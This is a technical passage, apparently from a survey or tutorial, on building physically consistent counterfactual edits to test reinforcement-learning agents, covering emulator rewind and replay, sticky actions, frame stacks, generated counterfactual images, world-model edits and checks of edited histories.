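Rewinding and replaying the simulator follows these steps. The noise is the term w(t) in the earlier rule s(t+1) = f(s(t), a(t), w(t)). If the tester saved the random generator's state, they don't need to infer the noise, because the replay will produce the same values of w.

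In Pearl's scheme, anything that depends on the edited variable can change, including the agent's actions. Letting the agent choose again is therefore the ordinary counterfactual, provided that the tester reuses the random numbers that sampled its original actions. Suppose the agent originally gave "up" a probability of 0.8 and "down" 0.1, any random number below 0.8 selected "up", and the number drawn was 0.7. If the edit changes the probabilities to 0.5 and 0.4, the same draw selects "down". The edit caused that change, whereas a new draw could have changed the action by chance. Which draws produce a different action also depends on the order in which the code lists the actions, so the probabilities are a better measure of the edit's effect.

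Replaying recorded actions is a second intervention that holds the actions fixed. Causal inference researchers call the resulting effect a controlled direct effect. Here it is the effect of the ball's position on the agent's decision, excluding any effect through its actions in the previous four steps.

### Sticky actions and random seeds

With sticky actions, the noise matters even in a short replay. If the agent changes its action at all four decision steps and the chance of repetition is 25%, the chance that every change takes effect immediately is 0.75⁴, or about 32%. Two replays of the same actions can therefore put the paddle in different places.

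Machado and colleagues show how strongly this can affect a long sequence of actions by testing the Brute, an algorithm that searches for a good action sequence and mostly replays the best one it has found. With sticky actions, which gave the game a 25% chance of repeating the previous action, the Brute's average score fell from 6,909 to 308 in Asterix and from 1,432 to 148 in Space Invaders. DQN, which chooses actions based on its observations, was hardly affected in Space Invaders (673 without sticky actions and 687 with them). Part of the Brute's loss comes from having to search in a noisy game, so these figures overstate the effect of replay alone.

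Saving the random generator avoids the problem, but it isn't the default. In Farama Foundation's *Source code for shimmy.atari_env*, an Atari interface for Gymnasium, the state-saving function omits the generator unless the user sets include_rng to true. According to JuliaHub's documentation for a Julia version of the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE), repeated restores without the generator can lead to different outcomes. Random frame skips must be handled separately, because the Farama code draws them from a generator outside the emulator. Reseeding halfway through a game doesn't help, because it recreates the console and erases the current state.

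The tester also needs the last action the emulator carried out before the snapshot, because the first raw frame of the replay may repeat it. If the generator's state is lost, the tester may be able to infer from the images which actions stuck. For example, if the agent switched from "up" to "down" but the paddle kept rising for one more raw frame, the emulator repeated "up" once. The tester can then turn sticky actions off and send the inferred action for each raw frame. If several action sequences fit the images, the tester can replay each one and weight each result by the probability of its sequence.

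### Starting a new episode from the edited state

The tester can start a new episode from the edited state, so there are no frames from the old game. This suits questions about a whole game, such as whether an agent will go to a coin that has moved. It takes longer, because the agent usually has to play many episodes before the tester can compare scores.

The tester has to make the edit before the stacking code gets its first image. If the tester resets the game first and then edits it, the stacking code has already stored the unedited image, four times with Gymnasium's default padding. Suppose the ball starts at 42, the tester moves it to 56 after the reset, and the game advances one step. The agent sees 42, 42, 42, 58. Making the edit before the first image is stored gives 56, 56, 56, 56. That stack shows a motionless ball, but the agent saw the same kind of stack at the start of its training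 episodes.

Other start-up routines can undo or hide an edit. After a reset, the preprocessing runs some raw frames without input, so an edited ball can drift before the agent sees it. According to the Farama Foundation's ALE documentation, nothing moves in Breakout until the player presses the fire button, both at the start and after each lost life. An agent that never presses it may seem to be responding to the edit when the game hasn't started.

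Scores from edited starts can also be hard to compare. Machado and colleagues discuss a related practice, starting agents from states sampled from human play. They note that an agent started late in a game of Pong cannot score the 21 points possible in a full game. They also warn that it is difficult to choose meaningful starting states without introducing the researcher's bias.

HackAtari, built by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, similarly avoids mixed histories by changing the rules for the whole game. It offers more than 224 variations across more than 33 Atari games. In the Pong variant with the frozen opponent, which stops whenever the ball moves away from it, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues found that the agent trained on ordinary stacked images averaged −4.38 points, compared with a perfect 21 in normal Pong. An agent that saw the same objects with the background masked out averaged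 20 in the variant. Leftover frames from another game can't explain the first agent's low score, because every frame came from the altered game. The histories are realizable under the new rules, although the opponent's behavior would be impossible in the original.

### Regenerating a memory

For an agent with memory, the tester has to regenerate the memory as well as the recent frames. The most thorough way is to replay the episode from its first step with the edit in place, feed each new image to the network, and ignore the actions it chooses. If the network receives its previous action, the tester supplies the action that the game carried out. If a world model samples its latent state, the tester also has to repeat its random draws.

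This gives the agent a memory that contains nothing from the unedited game, but it can take a lot of computation. In the Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide*, the default episode limit is 108,000 raw frames, or 27,000 decision steps at the usual frame skip. A tester who edits a hundred late moments in such an episode would have to run the network on up to 2.7 million images. It may also be impossible to replay all the recorded actions, since an edit near the start could end the game early.

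Burn-in takes less computation. The tester rewinds part of the way, restores the memory that the agent had at that step, makes the edit, and replays long enough for the memory to adjust. Restoring the emulator doesn't restore the network's memory, so the tester has to save both at the same step. If the agent uses a frame stack, the last few frames of the burn-in also fill it.

The illustrative filter from the previous section needed 15 edited images before its velocity estimate was nearly correct. To test it with the ball at pixel 56, the tester would have to show the first edited image 14 steps earlier, when the real ball was at pixel 8 and the edited ball was at pixel 28. A burn-in more than a few steps longer would have to start before the opponent's last hit, while the ball was still moving left.

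That reverses the direction of the edit. Moving a ball that is travelling left 20 pixels to the right makes it reach the opponent ten steps later, so after the bounce it is 20 pixels behind where it would have been, which puts it at 16 at step t. To get it to 56, the tester has to move it 20 pixels to the left before the hit. This works only if the opponent reaches the ball ten steps sooner and the bounce sends it off at the same speed and angle.

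Each new edit should start from a saved copy of the original memory. Atrey and colleagues tested agents without memory, and they warn that their method would not work well for repeated edits on recurrent agents because these can remember what came before. If a tester moves the ball to 56, measures the response, and then moves it to 20 in the same run, the second response may partly reflect the first edit.

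### What the tools restore and what they leave behind

The ALE has the functions needed for rewind and replay, but they work on the emulator, below the code that builds the stack. According to Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, version 0.7.0 in 2021 added the option to save the random generator with the state and a function, setRAM, for writing to the console's memory. The same version fixed the last known problem with seeding the generator and made the ALE fully deterministic. From then on, a tester could recreate any moment from the seed and the recorded actions, without saving a state. Exact replay is less certain for an agent trained or recorded on an older version.

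In the Farama interface code, the restore function only passes the saved state to the emulator. It returns no image and doesn't change the frame stack, so if a tester restores the state from step t − 4 and immediately queries the agent, the agent still sees the stack from step t.

After a restore, even the emulator's own screen may be out of date. An answer in the Stack Overflow thread *how to restore previous state to gym environment*, which concerns an older version, reports that the screen and the memory readout keep their old values until the next action. The code in Docs.rs' *ale-sys 0.1.2*, also from before version 0.7.0, is consistent with this because its interface has separate functions for restoring the state, reading the screen and reading the memory. The release notes up to version 0.12.0, from May 2026, list no change to this behaviour, so the screen and memory readout are worth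 checking in any version.

A stale readout can spoil a replay without causing an error. Suppose the tester restores step t − 4, reads the ball's position and adds 20. The correct position is 28, but the readout still gives 36, so the tester writes 56 instead of 48. The replay then produces 58, 60, 62 and 64. Because this motion is smooth, checking the velocities would not reveal that the ball is 8 pixels too far to the right. The tester can avoid this by recording the image and memory values when saving the state, and using those values after restoring it.

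The planning library plangym can save a state with or without its random seed. Its get_image function reads the screen directly from the emulator and ignores any preprocessing, so it returns a full-size colour image that the agent couldn't use. To rebuild a frame stack, a tester has to step the game through the agent's own preprocessing.

Toybox and HackAtari also make their changes in the game, below the stacking code, so old images stay in the stack until new ones replace them. The tester can use OCAtari's object positions to check that a replay put the ball at 50, 52, 54 and 56.

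For MuJoCo, Gymnasium's set_state function takes positions (qpos) and velocities (qvel) together and recalculates the quantities that depend on them. It doesn't return an observation or update a frame stack. For an exact replay, the tester also has to save the simulation time, the internal state of any actuators, and the values the solver carries from one step to the next. Restoring only qpos and qvel can produce a slightly different movement, and the difference may grow large in a body that makes and breaks contact with the ground.

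The ALE's newer vector environment, which runs many games in parallel, is less suitable for rewinding. It skips, combines and stacks frames inside compiled code, and its guide describes functions for resetting and stepping games but none for saving or restoring them. A tester can run an agent trained there in the ordinary single-game environment, but has to match the settings. By default, the vector environment pads its stacks with zeros and turns sticky actions off, and the single-game setup does neither.

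## Making an edit consistent without a simulator

Rewind and replay works because the game draws the new frames. A tester who has only recorded observations, for example from a car or a robot, can instead search the recording for a similar moment, generate an edited image, use a learned model to predict what would follow a change, or fit a new path to the recorded one. With all of these except the search, the motion in the new frames doesn't come from the environment and may be wrong.

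### Generating an image that changes the action

The first generated edits for Atari agents were meant to explain an agent's choices to people. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as a minimally changed game image for which the agent would choose a different action, such as moving left instead of right. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual States for Atari Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Neal and colleagues, 2019), explains that the team didn't simply paste in or fill in regions of the screen because such changes easily break the rules of the game.

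The method separates the image features related to the agent's action from the rest of the image. An encoder compresses the current image to 16 numbers, and training penalizes it if another network can predict the agent's action probabilities from them. A generator then rebuilds the image from the 16 numbers and the action probabilities. Because the 16 numbers hold little information about the action, the generator has to rely on the probabilities to draw the features related to it, so changing the probabilities changes those features.

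To find suitable probabilities, the method searches a compressed version of the agent's own internal representation. If w₀ represents the original situation and a′ is the target action, the search looks for a nearby point w that minimizes

‖w − w₀‖² + log(1 − π(w, a′))

where π(w, a′) is the probability of a′ at w. The squared distance keeps w close to the original, and the logarithm falls as the target action becomes more likely.

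The agent's internal representation depends on four stacked frames, but the generator generates only the newest one. The procedure stops there and never runs the agent on the generated frame, so the other three slots in the stack stay empty.

Thirty people rated the realism of Space Invaders images from 1 to 6, giving generated images an average of 4.00 and real ones 4.97. Some generated images showed impossible scenes, such as two player submarines in Seaquest, which never occurred in the training data. The images still helped people pick out an agent that could not see its own ship. Of 30 people, 17 succeeded after watching videos and 27 after also studying the generated images. This is evidence about which objects an agent notices, but not about how it uses motion.

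In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) treat the problem as image translation. They group recorded frames by the action the agent chose and train a network called StarGAN to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. Training rewards images that look real, that a classifier assigns to the target action, and that can be translated back into the original. This generator also produces a single frame, so the researchers copy it into all four places in the stack to run the agent on it.

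Validity, the share of generated images for which the agent chooses the target action, was 46–59% for three Pac-Man agents and 53–70% for two Space Invaders agents, compared with 17–28% for the method by Olson and colleagues. In a user study, people who saw the generated images scored 1.65 out of 3 on identifying what the Pac-Man agents were pursuing, while those who saw none scored 0.8. Some participants complained about visual artifacts.

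### Filling the rest of the stack

A generated image placed only in the newest position creates the same false jump as a one-off edit. Repeating the image in all four positions, as Huber and colleagues did, avoids the jump but removes all motion from the input. The agent might then change its action because of the generated change or because the ghosts have stopped moving, and both cases count toward validity. Running the agent on four copies of the original image would help separate them. If the agent already chooses the target action on those copies, the switch should not be attributed to the generated change.

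The single-frame design may also lower validity. Each training frame is labelled with the action that the agent chose from a stack of frames, so two nearly identical frames can have different labels because the objects in them were moving differently. A generator that sees one frame can't learn that difference. Huber and colleagues kept the newest frame because it generally influences the decision most. The masking results of Shi and colleagues fit this reasoning, but they also showed that agents use the older frames.

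Gajcin and Dusparic argue more generally that the definition of a counterfactual used for classifiers doesn't carry over to agents that act in sequence. *SAFE-RL* (2024) reports that both methods often produce implausible or meaningless images, and attributes this to a lack of guidance about where in a large image to make changes. Its own method uses saliency as that guidance. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows a generated Ms. Pac-Man image in which the player's character is missing. The survey found only five methods that explain an agent through counterfactual states.

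A tester can also take real images from a recording. As a baseline, Olson and colleagues searched 25 million recorded steps for the most similar situation in which the agent had acted differently. If the tester also takes the three frames recorded just before the match, the stack is one the game really produced. But the match may differ from the original in many ways at once, and even 25 million steps did not always contain a close one.

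Another method, RACCER, searches for states that the agent could reach. According to *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026), it looks for a short sequence of actions that leads to a state where the agent makes the target choice, and it favours paths that the agent's policy would likely take. Every state along such a path has a real history. But the search has to run the environment, so it doesn't help a tester who has only a recording.

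### Changing a velocity instead of a position

An edit to an object's velocity leaves the object where it is, so nothing jumps. If the ball in the running example speeds up from 2 to 4 pixels per step at pixel 36, the next three stacks are:

| Decision step | Positions | Velocities |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 34, 36, 40 | 2, 2, 4 |
| 2 | 34, 36, 40, 44 | 2, 4, 4 |
| 3 | 36, 40, 44, 48 | 4, 4, 4 |

The ball still accelerates without a cause, but by 2 pixels per step instead of 20, and only two stacks show it.

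*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* builds its training data from edits of this kind. Two discs move and collide in a square arena. A simulator produces 5,120 pairs of runs, and the two runs in each pair share the same past and measurement noise. At the edit point, the simulator changes one component of one disc's velocity in one run, then continues both runs. Since everything else is the same at the edit point, including every position, any later difference between the runs comes from the edit.

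A recurrent world model with a memory of 192 numbers learns from these runs. The researchers then test whether they can make the same edit directly in the memory. They subtract the memory after an unedited observation from the memory after an edited one, collect 1,024 such differences, and find the few directions that account for most of the variation. A linear formula converts a requested velocity change into a distance to move along each direction. They add the combined change to the memory once, and the model predicts the next 12 steps without new observations.

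Four was the smallest number of directions tested that passed. The researchers then repeated the procedure on three newly trained models. Two passed both with and without collisions. The third passed with collisions but failed without them, with 71% of its predictions meeting all the criteria in that case. Random changes of the same size failed on all three models. A procedure fitted at step 7 also worked at steps 5, 6, 8 and 9 without refitting.

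Position edits did not work as well. The researchers moved a disc by 0.05, 0.10 or 0.20 units and kept its velocity. Their change to the memory passed the basic accuracy test, but so did a random change and no change at all, so passing was not evidence that the intended change had worked. Part of the reason may be that the shifts were small. In free flight, a shift of 0.20 stays at 0.20, while the largest velocity change, 0.264, moves the disc about 0.79 units off its original path over 12 steps of 0.25 time units. A prediction that ignores a small shift may therefore still be close enough to pass. This matters for testing because moving an object is one of the most common edits.

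The experiment also had advantages that a tester of a pixel-based agent lacks. The model received each disc's velocity as a number whenever the disc was visible, so it never had to infer motion from images. Half of its training runs contained an edit, so it had been trained on sudden changes of velocity. Making the pairs also required a simulator.

### Changing a force in a model learned from video

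An edit to a force disrupts motion even less, because position and velocity stay continuous and only the later acceleration changes. *FORCE* (Sood and Lee, 2026) makes such edits in a world model that learns from video without access to the simulator's state. Four objects move in a box, and springs connect two pairs of them. The model locates the objects in 16 frames and infers a force for every pair, with strength αd − β, where d is the distance between the two objects. It keeps α and β fixed while predicting the objects' positions in the next frames. The researchers remove a spring by setting both to zero. They can also change a spring's natural length, copy that length from another spring, or add a spring.

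They score the predicted positions rather than pixels. A separate decoder can draw the predicted scenes, but they use it only for illustrations. The score compares the change that the edit causes in the model with the change that it causes in the simulator:

Δ(model) = edited prediction − unedited prediction

Δ(simulator) = edited outcome − unedited outcome

The score is the average cosine of the angle between these two changes, so 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. If the model doesn't respond to the edit, it scores 0. Comparing changes is necessary because the model's ordinary prediction error was 1.5 to 11 times as large as the effect of an edit. But a cosine ignores size, so a model that moves an object 2 pixels in the right direction instead of 20 still scores 1.

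| Edit | Learned from video | Learned from exact positions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove a spring | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Change its natural length | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Copy another spring's length | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Add a spring | 0.29 | 0.85 |

The figures for exact positions come from a single training run, but the gap is large. Sood and Lee could explain part of it, and most of that part came from errors in velocity. The model's estimate of each object's velocity at the start of a prediction was off by about 65%. On their development clips, giving the model information about which objects were connected raised the score for removing a spring from 0.20 to 0.25. Adding the true starting velocities raised it to 0.38, and adding the true positions as well did not help further.

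Small position errors can cause large velocity errors. If each measured position of the Pong ball is independently off by about 1 pixel, the difference between two consecutive positions is off by about 1.4 pixels (√2). That is 70% of the ball's speed of 2 pixels per step. Measuring across three steps instead reduces the error to about 0.5 pixels per step, but only if the ball keeps a constant speed.

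When Sood and Lee added noise to exact positions, performance collapsed. Beyond about 1.7 pixels of noise, the model predicted worse than if it had assumed no forces acted, and the positions it extracted from video were off by 3.8 pixels. The model did worst on small edits. Among the fifth of cases with the smallest true effects, the predicted change pointed the wrong way on average for three of the four edits. A tester who keeps an edit small to make it realistic may therefore get the least reliable prediction of its effects.

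The method also assumes that a force between two objects lasts for the whole clip, as a spring's does, so it doesn't cover brief contacts such as a ball hitting a paddle.

### How frame rate limits the motion a recording shows

Brief contacts are hard to recover from a recording because they can happen between frames. *Filtered-CoPhy* (Janny, Baradel and colleagues, 2022) introduced a set of simulated videos for predicting how blocks and balls would have moved from a different starting arrangement. An earlier dataset used 5 frames per second, which was too slow to show falling blocks hitting the ground, so *Filtered-CoPhy* used 25.

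To check that choice, they trained a network to predict one second of a block tower's motion from the previous second. The mean squared error in the final positions was 0.0458 at 5 frames per second, 0.0397 at 15 and 0.0374 at 25, then rose slightly to 0.0393 at 45. They describe 25 frames per second as the best trade-off between showing collisions accurately and the amount of training data.

The ball that bounced off the top wall in the previous section shows the problem. It moved at 3 pixels per step throughout, and its recorded distances from the wall were 5, 2, 1, 4 and 7 pixels. The distance changed by only 1 pixel in the step that contained the bounce. A tester who used that change as the velocity would predict that the ball reaches the wall at the next step, but by then it is 4 pixels from the wall and moving away. If every second frame is missing, the distances are 5, 1 and 7, and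 the bounce looks like an ordinary change of speed and direction.

An Atari agent with a frame skip of 4 receives 15 images per second, and the agents that Olson and colleagues used in most games, with a skip of 8, received 7.5. Anyone who records an agent's play for later editing should therefore save the raw frames as well as the agent's inputs. However, measurement error affects velocity estimates more at higher frame rates. With an error of 1 pixel per position, a velocity estimated from two neighbouring frames has an error of about 7 pixels per second at 5 frames per second and 35 at 25. To benefit from the higher rate, the tester has to average over several frames, but not across a bounce.

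Some recordings don't contain enough information to predict the result of an edit, whatever the frame rate. For example, a video of a motionless tower of blocks doesn't show which blocks are heavy, so it can't be used to predict how the tower would fall if one of them moved. Janny and colleagues simulated every combination of light and heavy blocks and rejected a scene if two combinations matched the recording but led to different outcomes after the edit. A network trained to identify the masses was right 56% of the time without this filter and 84% with it. A tester without a simulator can't run the same check, but can look in the recording for an event that would reveal the missing quantity.

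### Fitting a new path through recorded driving

In recorded driving data, a tester can shift a car's position and fit a smooth path through the new point. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained a driving model on such perturbed paths because imitating 30 million examples of human driving had not been enough for complex situations. The perturbations showed the model undesirable events, and additional loss terms penalized them. The resulting model handled complex situations in simulation and drove a real car.

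A worked example shows what the smooth path achieves. Suppose a car has driven straight at 10 metres per second, and the tester wants it half a metre further left at the moment of the test. Moving only the newest position, in a recording with ten frames per second, implies a sideways speed of 5 metres per second and an acceleration of 50 metres per second squared, about five times gravity. The tester can instead spread the shift over the previous two seconds with the curve

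y(s) = 0.5 (10s³ − 15s⁴ + 6s⁵)

where y is the shift in metres and s runs from 0 to 1 over the two seconds. The curve starts and ends with no sideways speed or acceleration.

| Seconds before the test | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the left, in metres | 0 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The sideways speed now peaks at about 0.47 metres per second and the sideways acceleration at about 0.72 metres per second squared, which is a gentle drift within a lane. A car can't slide sideways, so the tester also has to turn it by up to 2.7 degrees at this speed to follow the path. At 2 metres per second, the same curve would require about 13 degrees. The tester must also change the recorded steering and speed readings to match.

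The fitted path must match how the edited object moves. A smooth curve suits a car because a driver can steer along it, but it doesn't suit the Pong ball, which travels in straight lines between bounces. The path must also fit the rest of the scene. Other road users in the recording reacted to where the car really was, so a new path may pass too close to a cyclist who would have moved aside. Perturbed paths may also be familiar to an agent trained on them, which makes the edit less disruptive but the result harder to generalize to agents trained only on recorded driving.

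Bansal and colleagues used a perception system to process the sensor data before it reached the driving model. For a model that receives camera images directly, moving the car changes the view in every frame. A half-metre sideways shift moves an object 10 metres away by about 2.9 degrees in the image but one 50 metres away by only 0.6 degrees, so sliding the whole picture sideways doesn't work. A learned driving simulator can reconstruct the scene from the recorded sensor data and render it from the new path. The simulator needs the distance to every surface and the motion of every other vehicle, and it has to fill in whatever the original cameras didn't capture. A parked car placed at the wrong distance will seem to drift as the shift grows.

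### When a learned model's errors enter the edit

Using a learned model to build a consistent history is partly circular. The tester needs the model because the true motion after the edit is unknown, but the model supplies only its own estimate of that motion. Suppose a model overestimates the Pong ball's velocity by 65%, the size of error that Sood and Lee measured, and moves the ball 3.3 pixels per step instead of 2. A generated history that ends at 56 would then place the ball at 46.1, 49.4, 52.7 and 56. These positions are evenly spaced, so subtracting them reveals no jump. But an agent that looks five steps ahead would predict 72.5 instead of 66, and the tester would wrongly attribute the extra 6.5 pixels to the ball's new position.

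The tester can reduce this error by having the model redraw the unedited history too. With the same overestimate, the agent predicts the unedited ball at 52.5, and the difference between the two predictions is again 20 pixels, the true effect of the shift. Both the paired runs and the FORCE score rely on this kind of subtraction. It cancels the error exactly here because the error is the same in both histories and the illustrative agent's prediction is linear. A real model's error may depend on the ball's position or speed, as did the velocity errors that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider measured. A real agent may also respond differently once the apparent speed is wrong.

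The tester also can't rely on the model to check its own output. If a Dreamer agent's world model generates the edited frames, it will probably also assign them low surprise, because it makes the same errors when it predicts them. Recorded frames are a better check. The tester can hide part of an unedited recording, have the model fill it in, and compare the velocities in the generated frames with the real ones, particularly near bounces and at the speeds the edit will use.

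## Checking the edited history and interpreting the response

Before running the agent on an edited history, a tester can check the history against a recording of unedited play. Each object's speed should fall within its normal range, each frame should follow from the frames and actions before it, and the whole sequence should resemble ordinary play. These checks catch many mistakes, but none proves that a history is realizable. To interpret the agent's response, the tester has to compare several histories, because one edit usually changes more than one thing.

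### Comparing the motion with unedited play

The tester records unedited games, extracts positions the same way as from the edited frames, and calculates velocities and accelerations. Suppose the Pong ball's horizontal speed in these games is between 1 and 5 pixels per decision step, and its acceleration in open play never exceeds 2, an amount that rounding alone can cause. The stack 30, 32, 34, 56 fails both checks, while 50, 52, 54, 56 passes.

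A single acceleration range for the whole game is too loose. A ball that hits a paddle at a speed of 5 and returns at the same speed has an acceleration of −10, so a range based on all frames would also accept a ball that reverses in the middle of the court. The tester should calculate one range for open play and another for the few pixels in front of each paddle.

### Comparing each frame with a prediction

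An action-conditioned model predicts the next frame from recent frames and the agent's actions. It can catch errors that a speed-range check misses, such as a paddle that moves down after the agent chose "up". Lin, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies with Visual Foresight*, trained such models on a million frames from each of five Atari games. They ran a four-frame DQN agent on the observed frame and on the predicted one, and flagged the frame if the two sets of action probabilities differed too much. When an attacker altered about half the frames, this method compared favourably with three detectors that used one image at a time.

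A tester who moves a ball has to adapt the method, because Lin and colleagues dealt with tiny pixel changes designed to fool the agent. They expected these changes to have little effect on the prediction model, but moving a ball does affect it. After seeing the ball at 32, 34 and 56, the model may predict a position near 58 or even 78, so the method can flag the genuine next frame, where the ball is at 38. Comparing actions also misses any impossible frame that doesn't change the agent's action. To check the history itself, the tester should compare the ball's position in the predicted and edited frames.

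Colour changes can also raise prediction error, even when the motion is unchanged. Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev (2026), in *When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims*, tested three action-conditioned models. Reversing the actions while keeping the recorded frames raised the error in all three, so the models use the actions. But changing colours without moving anything raised it too. In a block-pushing task, one colour change raised a model's error by 0.050, compared with 0.003 for mismatched actions. Redrawing a ball in slightly the wrong shade could therefore raise the error more than making it jump impossibly.

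The comparison should look only one step ahead, because errors build up quickly over longer predictions, as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider found.

### Checking the whole sequence

An out-of-distribution detector measures how much an input differs from its training data. If the tester trains one on single frames, it will accept a ball at pixel 56, because the ball often passes through that point. The tester needs to train the detector on whole stacks and the actions between their frames.

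A simple version finds the most similar stack in the recording. For 30, 32, 34, 56, the closest straight path at a speed of 5 or less is 30.5, 35.5, 40.5, 45.5. The errors are 0.5, 3.5, 6.5 and 10.5 pixels, so the distance (the square root of the sum of their squares) is about 12.8. Shifting the whole stack gives a distance near zero if the recording contains a ball on the shifted path.

This works on positions but not on raw pixels. A small ball 5 pixels out of place can mismatch the recorded image in as many pixels as one 20 pixels out of place. Learned features can also fail. Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) note in *IntPhys 2* that an earlier benchmark, which measured how far out of distribution impossible videos were for action-recognition models, produced no evidence that the models understood physics.

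### How well predictive models notice impossible motion

The strongest early results came from V-JEPA, a model trained to predict learned features, instead of pixels, for hidden parts of natural videos. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) showed it matched pairs of videos in which only one contained a physically impossible event. They counted an answer as correct if the impossible video gave the larger prediction error. V-JEPA scored 98% on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, where guessing gives 50%. A model that predicts pixels did only slightly better than untrained networks. These are best-case figures, because the team chose the length of past video that gave the best score for each physical property.

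The results varied with the kind of impossibility. A smaller V-JEPA scored 86% on IntPhys videos that tested whether objects move continuously, compared with 51% for untrained networks. On GRASP, it showed no significant gain for collisions or for solid objects passing through each other. A similar model might therefore detect a ball that jumps across the court but miss one that passes through a paddle. Garrido and colleagues found that the largest error in a video worked better than the average error for judging single videos. The largest error suits one-off edits because averaging over a long clip would dilute the error from a brief jump.

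IntPhys 2 is harder than the original benchmark, with realistic scenes, moving cameras and events in which something temporarily hides the object. Each scene comes in four versions. For example, a ball either changes course or rolls straight, with or without a brick in its way, so the same path is possible in one version and impossible in another. The table compares accuracy on the original benchmark and on IntPhys 2's held-out videos.

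| | IntPhys | IntPhys 2 |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA | 98.3% | 54.7% |
| V-JEPA 2 | 87.2% | 56.4% |
| Cosmos-4B | 85.4% | 48.8% |
| VideoMAEv2 | 59.4% | 53.5% |
| People | not listed | 92.4% |

The low scores apply mainly to hidden objects and are weaker evidence about a ball in plain view. A model trained on the agent's own game may also do much better. When Maes and colleagues tested their model in the environments it was trained on, teleported objects clearly raised its surprise.

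A tester must also judge a single history on its own, which is harder than choosing between two videos. Hristov and colleagues tested this with V-JEPA 2 and a falling sphere. The sphere either stopped at the height of a platform or fell past it, and the platform was either solid or had an opening. Stopping is possible only on the solid platform, and falling past is possible only through the opening. The model's average error was higher for stopping in both cases, so by this measure the impossible fall through the solid platform was less surprising than stopping on it.

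They then set one error threshold on separate scenes and applied it to 256 new arrangements. The threshold's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on possible and on impossible clips, was 53.9%. It wrongly flagged about 69% of the possible clips, including every clip in which a sphere came to rest on the solid platform. A tester should therefore compare an edited history with unedited histories of the same kind, such as bounces with bounces. Khan adds that accuracy can reach its maximum on easy changes, so the difference in surprise between normal and altered cases is often more informative.

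A history can pass every check and still be impossible. The persistently edited ball that passes through the paddle keeps a normal speed, and a model that handles collisions badly may fail to flag it. Failing a check doesn't prove that a history is impossible either, because the recording may lack a rare but legitimate event. The best evidence that a history is realizable is a replay in which the game produces those frames from a valid starting state.

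### Four histories that separate the causes

Comparing four histories helps to separate a response to the ball's new position from a response to its higher apparent speed or to the impossible jump:

- **Unedited:** 30, 32, 34, 36
- **Whole-stack shift:** 50, 52, 54, 56
- **Fast ball:** 41, 46, 51, 56
- **Newest frame only:** 30, 32, 34, 56

The last three histories have the same newest frame. The fast ball moves 5 pixels per step, which the game permits in this example. To produce this history, the tester rewinds four steps, puts the ball at 36, sets its speed to 5, and replays. The tester should also keep the ball's direction, its height in the newest frame, and the paddle positions the same in all four histories.

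The action probabilities below are invented to illustrate the method. The last row is a sham edit, in which the tester erases the ball and redraws it in the same place.

| History (invented data) | Up | Stay | Down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Whole-stack shift | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Fast ball | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Newest frame only | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Sham edit | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.10 |

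The tester can compare two rows using the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. It is 0 when the rows are identical and 1 when no action has a positive probability in both.

| Comparison | What differs | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited and whole-stack shift | Position | 0.15 |
| Whole-stack shift and fast ball | Speed, within the permitted range | 0.15 |
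| Unedited and fast ball | Position and permitted speed | 0.30 |
| Fast ball and newest frame only | A possible past or an impossible one | 0.55 |
| Whole-stack shift and newest frame only | Consistent or broken motion | 0.50 |
| Unedited and newest frame only | Position, speed and consistency | 0.50 |
| Unedited and sham edit | Only the redrawing | 0.02 |

A study that used only the newest-frame edit would report a distance of 0.50 and might attribute all of it to the ball's position, which accounts for only 0.15. The study would also get the direction of the effect wrong, since moving the ball consistently raises the probability of "up" from 0.30 to 0.45, while moving it in one frame lowers it to 0.20.

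Unlike distances, changes in one action's probability can be added across the comparisons. For "up", the total change of −0.10 is the sum of +0.15 from position, +0.15 from permitted speed and −0.40 from the impossible past. This breakdown depends on the order of the comparisons, because the agent may respond to speed differently at pixel 36 than at pixel 56.

The −0.40 may also include a response to extreme speed. The broken stack's last step is 22 pixels and its average step is 8.7, both well above 5. A fifth stack, 30, 39, 47, 56, helps separate these effects because the ball starts and ends at the same pixels as in the broken stack but moves at an almost constant speed. If the agent responds similarly to both stacks, it is probably responding to the average speed. If it responds only to the broken stack, the jump itself matters. The tester can't build a matching stack with a constant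 speed of 22, because the oldest ball would be at pixel −10, outside the image.

### Sham edits

Each real edit needs its own sham edit to show how much of the response comes from the editing process. If the tester redraws the ball in all four frames for the whole-stack shift, the sham should redraw it in all four without moving it. For a state edit, the sham is a replay with no change. Avery and colleagues run such a "null intervention" for every state they test and compare their edits against it.

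To find out whether the agent reacts to any sudden jump, the tester can make a small, irrelevant mark jump by 22 pixels in the newest frame. A strong response would suggest that part of the agent's response to the edited ball comes from the sudden jump rather than from the ball itself. The tester can check that the mark is irrelevant to the agent by moving it smoothly first.

The same approach works for checks on the input. IntPhys 2 includes a small set of scenes rendered three times, with easily missed differences such as drifting clouds. The variation between these renderings shows how much a model's surprise changes when nothing physical has changed. The tester should call an edited history surprising only if it raises the model's surprise by more than this variation.

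### Choosing a distance and reporting uncertainty

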